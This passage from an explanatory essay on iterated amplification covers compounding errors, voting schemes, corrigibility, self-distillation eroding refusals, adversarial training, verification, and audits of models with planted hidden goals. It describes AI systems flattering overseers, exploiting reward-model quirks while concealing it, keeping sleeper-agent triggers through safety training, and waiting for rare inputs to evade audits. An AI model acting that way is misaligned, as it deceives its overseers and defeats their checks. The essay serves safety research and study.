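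A cap protects only against behavior that the copy rarely shows. Even a 1.6 percent rate produces 16,000 flattering reports in a million. If copying has already made a fault common, such as a bias toward rail, the penalty helps preserve it.

No distance measure can separate good new ideas from tricks, because the copy rarely gives either and the overseer rates both highly. Suppose one in a million of the copy's answers advises asking the harbor master, because the office never says it. With the ferry points from before and a penalty of β = 0.2, the trained student would give that advice about 17 times in a million, though the same penalty allows flattery in 96 percent of reports.

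## Whether errors grow or shrink over many rounds

Suppose a round of training leaves a student that slants one verdict in a hundred, and that student becomes the official's assistant in the next round. If she asks five copies of it for help with each question, and one bad subanswer is enough to spoil her verdict, 4.9 percent of her verdicts are bad (1 − 0.99⁵). Even if each new student copies her verdicts perfectly, the rate reaches 22 percent after a second round and 72 percent after a third.

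Christiano described this problem in 2016 and proposed adding a step he called *reliability amplification* to each round. In this step, several copies of a model work together so that the group fails less often than any one of them.

### Three copies and a vote

Engineers have long made unreliable machines more reliable by running each computation three times and taking the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with probability *a*, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens with probability 3a² − 2a³. For *a* = 1 percent, that is about 0.03 percent. Tripling the computation therefore reduces the error rate from *a* to the order of *a*².

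A majority vote works only if the good copies give the same answer, but two honest assistants asked to write to a builder will write different letters. Christiano therefore used approval voting. Three copies talk, then each proposes an action. Each copy approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

How much the vote helps depends on how well good copies recognize good proposals. The chance that exactly one of the three copies is bad is about 3*a*. If the other two can't tell which proposal is bad, the bad one wins a third of those votes and the error rate is still *a*. If the bad proposal wins one vote in ten, the rate falls to 0.3*a*. The rate falls to the order of *a*² only if the good copies always spot the bad proposal. When the official splits a question into five parts, the vote has to cut the error on each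 part more than fivefold to break even, so a lone bad proposal must win fewer than one vote in 15.

Christiano pointed out other conditions. The bad copy must not be much smarter than the others, or it will steer the discussion. In a long negotiation, a vote on the first email commits the group to one assistant's plan, and if that assistant fails later, the others must be able to continue from shared notes. Arguing also takes time from the task, so each vote reduces capability. If a capability step multiplies the error rate by 5 and a vote divides it by 3, each step needs about 1.5 votes to offset the added errors, and it must gain more capability than those votes lose. Christiano thought a suitable combination was plausible but far from certain.

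### How much error each round may add

The student also makes fresh errors when it learns from the voted answers. For a yes-or-no question, suppose distillation flips the answer with probability *s*. The error rate after the round is then

a′ = s + (1 − 2s)(3a² − 2a³),

because a flip spoils a correct answer but repairs a wrong one. This is an illustration, and it assumes that all errors are independent. With *s* = 1 percent, an error rate of 5 percent falls to 1.7 percent, then 1.1 and then 1.03, where it stays. A hundred further rounds would not raise it.

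The same formula describes a three-input majority gate in an electronic circuit when the gate itself fails with probability *s*. John von Neumann studied such circuits in 1952. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) describes his concern that noise might accumulate over a long computation until the output hardly depended on the input. Von Neumann noticed that voting stops helping once *s* reaches 1/6.

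When *a* is just under one half, the vote multiplies the small remaining advantage over guessing by 1.5, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2*s*. If *s* is above 1/6, the product of these factors is below 1, so the advantage shrinks every round. With *s* = 20 percent, an error rate of 5 percent rises to 20, 26, 30 and 33 percent over four rounds and continues toward 50.

| Fresh error per round | Error rate after many rounds |
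|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that tree-shaped circuits of three-input gates can tolerate a gate error rate of up to exactly 1/6, however the gates are arranged. Evans and Schulman extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 23 percent.

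So far the vote has only preserved an answer. An amplified overseer also splits questions, which multiplies the chances to fail. Suppose it splits each question into *k* parts, puts each part to three copies and needs every part to be right. For small error rates,

a′ ≈ 3ka² + s.

The error rate can settle only if *s* is at most 1/(12k). For five parts (k = 5), that limit is 1.7 percent, a tenth of von Neumann's 1/6. With *s* = 1 percent, the rate settles near 1.2 percent if it starts below about 5.4 percent. If it starts at 6 percent, it rises to 6.4, 7.1, 8.7 and 12.2 percent over the next four rounds and keeps rising. Voting also increases the calls per question from 5 to 15. Von Neumann's design alternated computing with voting in much the same way, and his proof covered only gates that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time.

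Just above the limit, the error rate can rise slowly for several rounds before it rises sharply. With *s* = 2 percent and five parts, an error rate that starts at 2 percent reaches 4.0 percent after five rounds, 5.7 percent after eight, and 14.6 percent after eleven. Someone who watched only the first five rounds could easily conclude that the process was under control.

### When the copies fail together

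The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of this calculation. The three copies run on the same weights, so they are likely to share any mistake the student picked up in distillation. Voting among them doesn't remove such mistakes, which make up most of the fresh error *s*.

Suppose a share *r* of each copy's errors is common to all three. Voting can't remove these shared errors, so an error rate of at least *ra* remains, and with five parts the overseer's error rate is at least about 5*ra*. If more than a fifth of the errors are shared, the error rate grows from round to round however many copies vote. Models from separate training runs may share fewer errors. In the 2025 multiplication experiment, agreement among five separately trained models kept the training data accurate enough to continue. But Go networks with different designs were vulnerable to the same attack, so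 separate training doesn't guarantee that models will avoid shared errors.

Voting can even make failure more likely on some inputs. If each copy fails on a particular question 60 percent of the time, a majority of three fails about 65 percent of the time. Christiano treats such inputs as a separate problem. *Security amplification* is meant to make an attacker work much longer to find them.

He illustrated it with a model that fails whenever it reads a certain harmless-looking phrase. If the system splits each text so that no copy reads a whole sentence, no copy sees the whole phrase. The copies might still produce the phrase when they write to each other, but they can vary their wording at random. If the phrase then turns up one time in a thousand, the failure is rare and an attacker can no longer count on it. A vote can reduce it further.

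A wrong argument that convinces everyone who reads it is harder to handle, because somebody has to evaluate it eventually. Christiano hoped that an official who reviewed a record of how she was convinced would often notice the mistake. Some arguments might pass every such review, and more rounds would not protect her from them. He later added that splitting up the input can't work on its own. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses a student inherits from people, and distillation can introduce new ones, such as KataGo's blindness to rings.

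### Whether a corrigible system corrects itself

No part of a noisy circuit stores the original answer. According to Sun, a gate that fails with probability *s* passes on at most (1 − 2s)² of the information it receives about an input. At *s* = 1 percent, a single chain of 20 gates retains at most 45 percent, and only additional paths from the input can make up the loss. In Christiano's scheme, by contrast, the human returns in every round, and if the assistants try to find out what she wants, errors could shrink without any vote.

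Christiano's claim that corrigible agents correct drift rests on the hope that errors shrink over successive rounds. *Corrigibility* pictures a series of AI systems that design their successors as walking either along a balance beam, where any slip is final, or along the bottom of a ravine, where a step to the side leads back down. Christiano also describes a basin of attraction, a region in which a system tends to move toward the same resting place wherever it starts.

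Suppose every round adds one unit of deviation from what the official wants. If each system passes on the preferences it has, the deviation can reach 100 units after 100 rounds. If each system instead removes half of the deviation it finds, the total never exceeds 2 units, because at 2 units a system would remove one unit and the round would add one back.

Christiano expects the correction because a system that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly can still predict that she would like the approximation to improve and that she doesn't want to be misled. He thinks that judging whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing a good deception, and that systems will get better at this judgment as they become smarter. He admits that some small changes would still prevent the correction, and his argument mostly concerns inputs like those in training.

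Armstrong's objection that power changes what counts as aligned applies here too. In a discussion of his argument, a commenter imagined an AI that starts at one watt and uses ten times as much electricity after every round. Nobody would mind for several rounds, but after ten it would use 10 gigawatts. The flaw was there from the start, but a system that corrects only what its overseer objects to would not have corrected it in the early rounds.

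Wei Dai objects that the overseer may be wrong about her own values. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he asks what happens if she favors advisers who agree with her, or has no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs. A corrigible AI would help her get what she currently wants more effectively. We can conclude that this is good only if we assume that people with distorted values tend to drift toward better ones. But if that were true, Dai argues, an AI that learned human values slightly wrong might recover in the same way, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

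One respondent thought the basin is probably wide in some directions and thin in others. An AI that tried to work out values the way people do might find its own mistakes faster than it made new ones, while one that kept building from its current best guess would wander at random. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, since he estimated that about three people worldwide were working on the relevant questions. Another respondent thought corrigibility at least makes it less likely that wrong preferences become permanent. Dai answered that an official with bad habits of thought could make them permanent herself, and that those habits might be easier to notice by examining an AI that had learned them.

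Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, doubts that the corrections continue for long enough. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he imagines engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years at sea. They will quickly fix every leak they can see. After that, they can learn nothing more from testing on the lake, and they need a theory of how storms and salt water differ from it.

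For an AI, the equivalent of the storm might be its situation after helping run ten large research projects and redesigning parts of itself. Gillen expects developers to remove visible faults by training against examples of them, which may only teach the model to pass the tests. A cooperative AI could report the flaws it notices, but it would also have to guess which of its habits would change under conditions it has never faced. In the arithmetic above, half of the deviation disappears each round only if someone can detect it, and undetected deviation accumulates as on the balance beam.

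Gillen concludes that this path is nearly certain to fail because he can list hidden flaws that could pass every available test. He acknowledges that listing flaws this way can exaggerate the danger, and that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds somewhat. His argument gives a reason to expect the correction to stall, but not an estimate of how much dangerous deviation would remain.

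### Models trained on their own output

Researchers have tested simpler loops than Christiano's, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. The best-known result is *model collapse*, which Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024. *RAG Collapse* (2026) summarizes their finding that a language model's answers lose diversity until they no longer resemble the original data. A fair die illustrates how this happens. If you roll it ten times, there is a 73 percent chance that at least one number never comes up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, any missing number will never come up again.

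Rare good behavior could disappear in the same way. If a student warns about an inflated forecast in one answer out of 10,000 and the next training set has 10,000 answers, there is a 37 percent chance that the set contains no warning. A neural network trained on that set won't reduce the probability of a warning to exactly zero, but it will have no example to learn the behavior from. The effect may be weaker in practice than Shumailov and colleagues found. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in which Schaeffer and colleagues argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions.

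*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports a stable case. If a model trains on exact samples of its own answers, the average gradient is zero because the model already gives those answers the right probabilities. With a single pass over such samples, the entropy of the model's output (how widely it spreads its probabilities) stayed flat for five rounds. When self-training did change the model, it changed its confidence far more than its knowledge. This matters if a student is meant to ask a person when it is unsure, because it could become surer of its mistakes while its accuracy stayed the same. Keeping only the answers the model was most confident about made overconfidence worse, though this result comes from one training run.

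Assistants' votes can also fail to be independent because they share a seed, the starting number from which a computer calculates the pseudo-random numbers it uses to choose words. Three assistants with the same seed and prompt would cast the same vote three times. Liu (2026), in *Break Step*, found that text degraded quickly when all requests shared one seed and the pipeline reused it in every generation. When Liu changed either condition, two models from the StableLM family still produced varied text after three generations. After three generations with both conditions, one model had learned to favor a phrase that opened 46 percent of its answers, even when each request had its own seed.

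Without the reused seed, five of the models drifted slowly and three became incoherent. Their diversity scores stayed high, so a developer who tracked only diversity would have missed the problem.

Commercial models offer only weak evidence about how safety changes over generations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models (by 8 and 10 percent) and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (by 7 and 5 percent). Releases differ in many ways besides how much they learned from their predecessors, so these figures can't isolate the effect of repeated distillation.

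### A safe model that trains itself to be unsafe

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, directly tested how repeated self-distillation affects safety. The models initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests they were given. Each update used context distillation to train the current model on its own outputs, and the teacher differed from the student only in having a short cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls." After each small update, the new model became the next teacher.

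They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, none of which had appeared in training.

| Training, with the teacher writing the text | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 26% |
| Harmful requests, cue "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| Selected harmless requests, cue "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

Performance on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact. The effect also appeared when a simulated user gave feedback instead of a fixed cue, and Qwen3's compliance then rose to as much as 64 percent. The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and at first praised them.

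The researchers report each model at the stage of training where its combined score on two safety benchmarks was worst, so these figures are peaks. The harmless requests in the table came from a search for ones whose training updates would make harmful answers more likely, and harmless requests chosen at random did not cause the problem. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also grades how harmful an answer is, models trained on the selected requests scored only 24 and 21 percent. With enough further training, the models produced degenerate text, such as repetitions of the cue. The tests covered two model families, and nobody split questions or supervised a round, so the experiments don't test iterated amplification.

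It does show how a loop can go wrong when every step looks harmless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each round builds on the last change. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 answers, and the cue raises the odds by a fifth. The student learns the new odds, and the cue then raises them by another fifth. After ten rounds, the model complies in about 6 answers out of 10,000, and a reviewer who read 1,000 answers would have an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. After 50 rounds, it complies 48 percent of the time. The gap between teacher and student is about two millionths of a nat in the first round and only about four thousandths after 50 rounds.

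The effect depends on which way the cue pushes the model. With the cue "Do not help with my request," compliance fell or stayed about the same. The researchers don't yet know which other cues are safe.

Safety declined more in larger models. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance in the 32-billion-parameter model rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to larger models responding more strongly to their input. Distillation depends on that response, because a student can learn from a teacher only if the extra context changes the teacher's answers.

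## Testing and repairing the distilled model

A reviewer who reads 1,000 answers will often miss a fault that appears in 6 out of every 10,000. Developers can look for bad behavior deliberately instead of reading more ordinary answers. In February 2018, Christiano discussed three ways to do this: searching for inputs that make the student fail (adversarial training), trying to prove that no such inputs exist (verification), and studying how the student reaches its answers (transparency). He considered worst-case behavior one of the most likely reasons that systems built with current methods might be impossible to align.

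Christiano wanted these techniques to prevent only malign failures, so the student could still make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a ferry timetable. He hoped that staying well clear of irreversible actions would not be much harder than doing the task, and that training could favor students that keep this distance. A commenter objected that an AI helping to prevent a nuclear war can't treat avoiding catastrophe as separate from its task, because many of its small decisions might be wrong in the same way. Christiano agreed that he had spoken carelessly and said he was trying to rule out only failures in which the system works against its overseer.

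### Searching for inputs that cause failure

In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the student would do something terrible. The overseer judges the student's answers, the failures go into the student's training data with better answers, and the search starts again. For the transit student, the adversary might write plans with inflated forecasts, or plans that give the student an excuse to ask for control of the ticketing system.

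The repaired student behaves well on every input the adversary found. To illustrate the limits of this method, Christiano imagines a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would turn up the first 23 failures, and a thousand times as much computation would add only ten more. The world outside the lab is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will eventually trigger some of the failures the adversary missed.

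Redwood Research tried the method in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, who worked on the project, credits Christiano with splitting alignment into the problems of judging whether an action was good and avoiding rare catastrophes. Redwood worked on the second, using a deliberately simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, sometimes using a tool that helped them rewrite the text. The classifier then trained on these examples.

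Even before adversarial training, the classifier with a strict threshold reduced the share of injurious continuations of ordinary stories from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, or 30 in a million. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. In Christiano's illustration, the search time doubles from one failure to the next, so this gain equals a single step. The models are now old, but the gap between ordinary and adversarial inputs also appeared in Go programs, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will continue to lag behind average ability.

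Adversarial training can even hide a fault. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. They then found other prompts that provoked the same behavior and trained the models against it. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger, so the training had mainly taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely.

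Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected more generally that an adversary has to find every way the student can fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that developers would have trouble knowing that it had.

Christiano plans to make the search one of the overseer's regular tasks. About half of the overseer's tasks would be to check whether the current student can behave malignly. If the overseer misses a fault in 10 percent of tests, that is much better than a student that does harm on 10 percent of inputs. Three independent tests would all miss the fault only once in 1,000 times.

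A commenter replied that the assistants could do well on average and still fail on the one student that matters. Christiano answered that tests of the current student make up the average, so assistants that kept failing them could not be doing well. The theory he relies on limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. He accepted that there could be 1,000 bad results in a row, in which case developers would have to run the test 1,001 times. The commenter then asked about mistakes after release, when people may be too slow to correct them. Christiano agreed that these could happen, but he was fairly optimistic that people's role could be reduced to answering questions so simple that the assistants trained on them would stay reliable in new situations.

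### Checking the student against a slow model of the overseer

Formal verification tries to prove that no input makes the student violate a specification, which is a precise rule for acceptable answers. DeepMind (2019) described adversarial testing, robust learning and formal verification as ways to find and remove errors that an ordinary test set doesn't reveal.

A verifier can't try every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible questions of 100 tokens. Verifiers instead analyze whole sets of inputs at once, and they keep this manageable by also allowing combinations of internal values that no real input can produce. Suppose a small network reads a number *x* between 0 and 1, copies it, and outputs the difference between the two copies. The true output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each copy must allow for one being 1 while the other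 is 0, so it can only establish that the output lies between −1 and 1. If no failure is possible even with these extra combinations, no real input can cause one, but a failure the verifier finds may be a false alarm.

Christiano thought such false alarms might be manageable if developers trained the student to be easy to verify and checked only a property it satisfies by a wide margin. Specifying what to check seemed harder, since nobody can write down a rule for "don't work against the official." He suggested using a slow model of the overseer to judge whether an answer to a question would be catastrophic. This model could be too slow for everyday use because it would run only during testing, but someone would first need to verify it or otherwise justify trusting it.

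Amplification offers a way to build trusted models one round at a time:

1. Start with a trusted model of the person, H, and a trusted assistant.
2. Combine them into a slow but trusted model of the first overseer.
3. Train a fast student and verify it against that slow model.
4. Use the verified student as the assistant in the next round.

This keeps the compute needed for the specification fairly low. In the transit example, the model of the official consults five verified assistants and combines their answers, which takes six calls instead of the 19,531 questions in the full tree. The hard part is then the first step. Christiano proposed starting with a small range of questions, with weaker models, or with an explicit and simple set of reasoning rules in place of the person. Even then, a model of H that wrongly accepted some kind of harmful answer could certify students that give it, and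 those students would help to judge the next one. Christiano acknowledged a related worry that could apply to this scheme, that an overseer reliable only on average might overlook obscure faults, but he wasn't sure how serious it was.

Shah thought the need for a specification would rule out verification unless it was combined with other methods. Most verification techniques assume unlimited, fast access to the specification, while consulting an overseer takes a lot of computation. Christiano replied that the specification here is only somewhat slower than the student, so verification should need only somewhat more computation.

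Shah accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, especially in complex environments. Christiano didn't think this was generally true. A network with random weights never schemes to take over a ticketing system, because it doesn't do anything coherent. If avoiding malign behavior is that easy and the task itself takes up nearly all of the student's capacity, verification might add little to the compute needed. Shah agreed that his own objection wasn't a clear obstruction, though neither of them had a measurement that could settle the question.

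### Looking inside, with help from a stronger overseer

Transparency techniques start with the trained student and a record of what happens inside it as it processes inputs, and ideally explain when it would behave badly. Christiano is hopeful because he thinks a malign failure has to use parts of the student that are also active during training, as in the example of aliens who breed humans to do math.

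Understanding those parts probably requires an overseer much smarter than the student. The other two techniques also need a strong overseer, because the overseer has to recognize a catastrophic answer even if the student has made it look reasonable. Christiano thought researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured a person overseeing a much smarter model.

Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains how amplification might help. The new student is stronger than the model it replaces but much weaker than many copies of that model working together. In Zhu's account, amplification adds more capability than distillation loses, so the overseer stays ahead. Most of the assurance that the student remains aligned is supposed to come from rating its actions and questioning it closely about its reasons.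 Imitation, which is commonly mistaken for what preserves alignment, is mainly there to get the student started.

Thorough questioning takes a lot of compute, so the overseer would question only a random sample of answers and penalize subversive behavior heavily. Suppose a subversive answer earns the student 1 extra point if nobody notices, and the overseer audits one answer in 100. If audits always catch subversion, a penalty of more than 99 points makes subversion lose points on average. If they catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed 199 points. But no penalty works against behavior that never occurs during training. A student that waits to misbehave until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would pass every audit of its answers.

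Once inspectors find a fault, developers can write examples of it and train the student to behave differently. Christiano warned that many generations of such repairs might remove only the faults people can understand. Developers who lack great confidence in their tools should treat a potentially catastrophic fault as a near miss and seriously rethink the project. Shah believed that transparency would make systems safer but could not guarantee safety, because nobody can be sure the tools reveal every failure in a form people understand.

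### Describing an input that nobody can construct

Relaxed adversarial training addresses triggers like the RSA-2048 factors by letting the adversary propose a *pseudo-input* instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input is a description, such as "the text contains the factors of RSA-2048," and the overseer judges what the student would do with an input that fits it. Christiano required that a good student be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and that the adversary be able to find a bad description easily if one exists.

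Without limits, the adversary could always propose "an input that makes the student want to kill everyone," which no student could pass. Christiano wanted to forbid descriptions like this. Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, instead has the overseer estimate two probabilities for a description *d* and multiplies them to get the student's penalty:

penalty = P(*d* is true of an input after release) × P(student acts unacceptably, given *d*).

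If the overseer thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance that the factors will appear and a 50 percent chance that the student would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.0005. The description about killing everyone now adds almost nothing to a good student's penalty, because the overseer will consider such an input extremely unlikely. However, the overseer has to do the work that the adversary avoided.

The second probability is strange, because nobody can sample inputs that contain unknown factors. Hubinger suggests instead asking the overseer to name a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if the description comes true and the student misbehaves, and refunds the price if the description never comes true. A price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The overseer is an amplified version of the student, so it should know about any condition the student knows how to check for.

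But an overseer made of copies of the student might also share the student's motives. Hubinger proposes keeping older versions of the model. If a fault takes some minimum number of training steps before it can corrupt the overseer, a version saved before that point can examine all the later ones. A binary search through 1,000 saved versions would find where the fault appeared in about ten checks, and developers could then retrain from just before it.

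Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default about whether a student is safe, so a student that nobody can understand gets a penalty even if it's harmless. This makes bad students easier to reject but good ones harder to accept, so the scheme needs a capable student that is also transparent enough to convince the overseer that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. The overseer must also consider how the student might change, because a student that is honest now might turn deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation.

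*Latent adversarial training* is a practical method related to this idea. The attacker changes the student's internal activity directly instead of searching for a text that would produce the change. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that this removed planted triggers more effectively than ordinary safety training, even though the trainers didn't know the triggers. However, the trainers did know what kind of bad behavior to train against, and the overseer of a new student might not.

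### Audits of models with planted goals

To measure how well inspection works, researchers plant a fault in a model and test whether other people can find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model invented documents about 52 quirks of the rating models used in AI training, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and not to reveal this. The model also exploited quirks that it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of pleasing rating models.

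Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three with access to its weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging for an overseer with full access to its student, but the documents in the training data described the quirks openly. A trait that passed to the student through subliminal learning would leave no comparable documents to search for.

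In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the hidden goal in 13 percent of single investigations, and that pooling findings from many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers could score the agent because they knew what they had planted, but a developer auditing a new student wouldn't know whether it had any hidden goals, or how many.

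Simpler tools can work when developers know what to look for. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Anthropic's models with planted triggers. Given one input on which the model was about to misbehave and one on which it wasn't, a probe rated the first as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. They cautioned that planting the triggers might itself make such behavior unusually easy to detect.

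Rare misbehavior is hard to catch even with a good probe. If a student misbehaves once in a million requests and the probe raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others, reviewers will get about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe might then miss the real case.

Repair is harder to judge than detection because a student that stops showing a fault may have lost it or may have learned when to hide it, as with the planted goal in OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming experiment. AI agents like those in Anthropic's 2026 study could let developers try many more repairs, but agents that optimized only for public benchmarks would also intensify the selection Christiano warned about. A safer test would withhold some faults and audit methods from the agents until the repair was finished.

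### What a safe student may cost

All of these methods use computation that a less careful developer could spend on making a stronger model. Suppose the overseer audits one answer in 100. If each audit takes the six calls of a one-level overseer, auditing adds about 6 percent to the number of calls. If each audit uses the full tree of 19,531 questions, the total rises to almost 200 times the original. To keep the total below ten times the original, developers could audit only about one answer in 2,200 with the full tree.

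Christiano has given different accounts of how much slowdown the approach could survive. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he thought a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom it. In *Prize for probable problems*, he said that a constant overhead "like 1x or 10x" would make him pessimistic without dooming the approach, but that an overhead that grew faster than the resources used by the unaligned system would doom it. He aimed for an overhead that grows more slowly than those resources. For example, if the overhead were their square root, it would add 0.1 percent to a system that uses a million units and 0.0001 percent to one that uses a trillion.

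In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one critic doubted that a safe version could keep up. He gave only a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long to build, because he expected a search over all possible networks to usually beat a search restricted to networks that people can trust. His estimate assumed that distillation uses only supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe, so a broader scheme might do better. He offered the estimate as a prior, without strong evidence either way.

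Another commenter, in the prize discussion, argued that the conflict arises in amplification. If using small pieces to protect H from manipulation also loses skills such as translation and creative insight, the system can be aligned or as good as its competitors, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training methods, not every source of ability. He treated the danger from a competitor trained on human data that might carry bad motives as a separate problem. This makes his goal more achievable, but a city choosing between two assistants would still see that one translates better.

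Slow progress wouldn't settle the dispute either. One participant in the AlphaGo Zero discussion observed that outsiders can't easily tell whether an approach has stalled because safe and competitive AI is too hard, because the idea is wrong, or because people started too early. Governments that wait for a clear answer before limiting unsafe systems might wait too long.

A system that is only somewhat safer could also tempt people to take more risk. A commenter on the prize post feared that amplified systems would look safe enough to deploy without a theory showing that they stay aligned over many rounds. Policymakers facing a war or strong economic competition might dismiss the remaining problems as esoteric, whereas an obviously dangerous system would at least make them hesitate.
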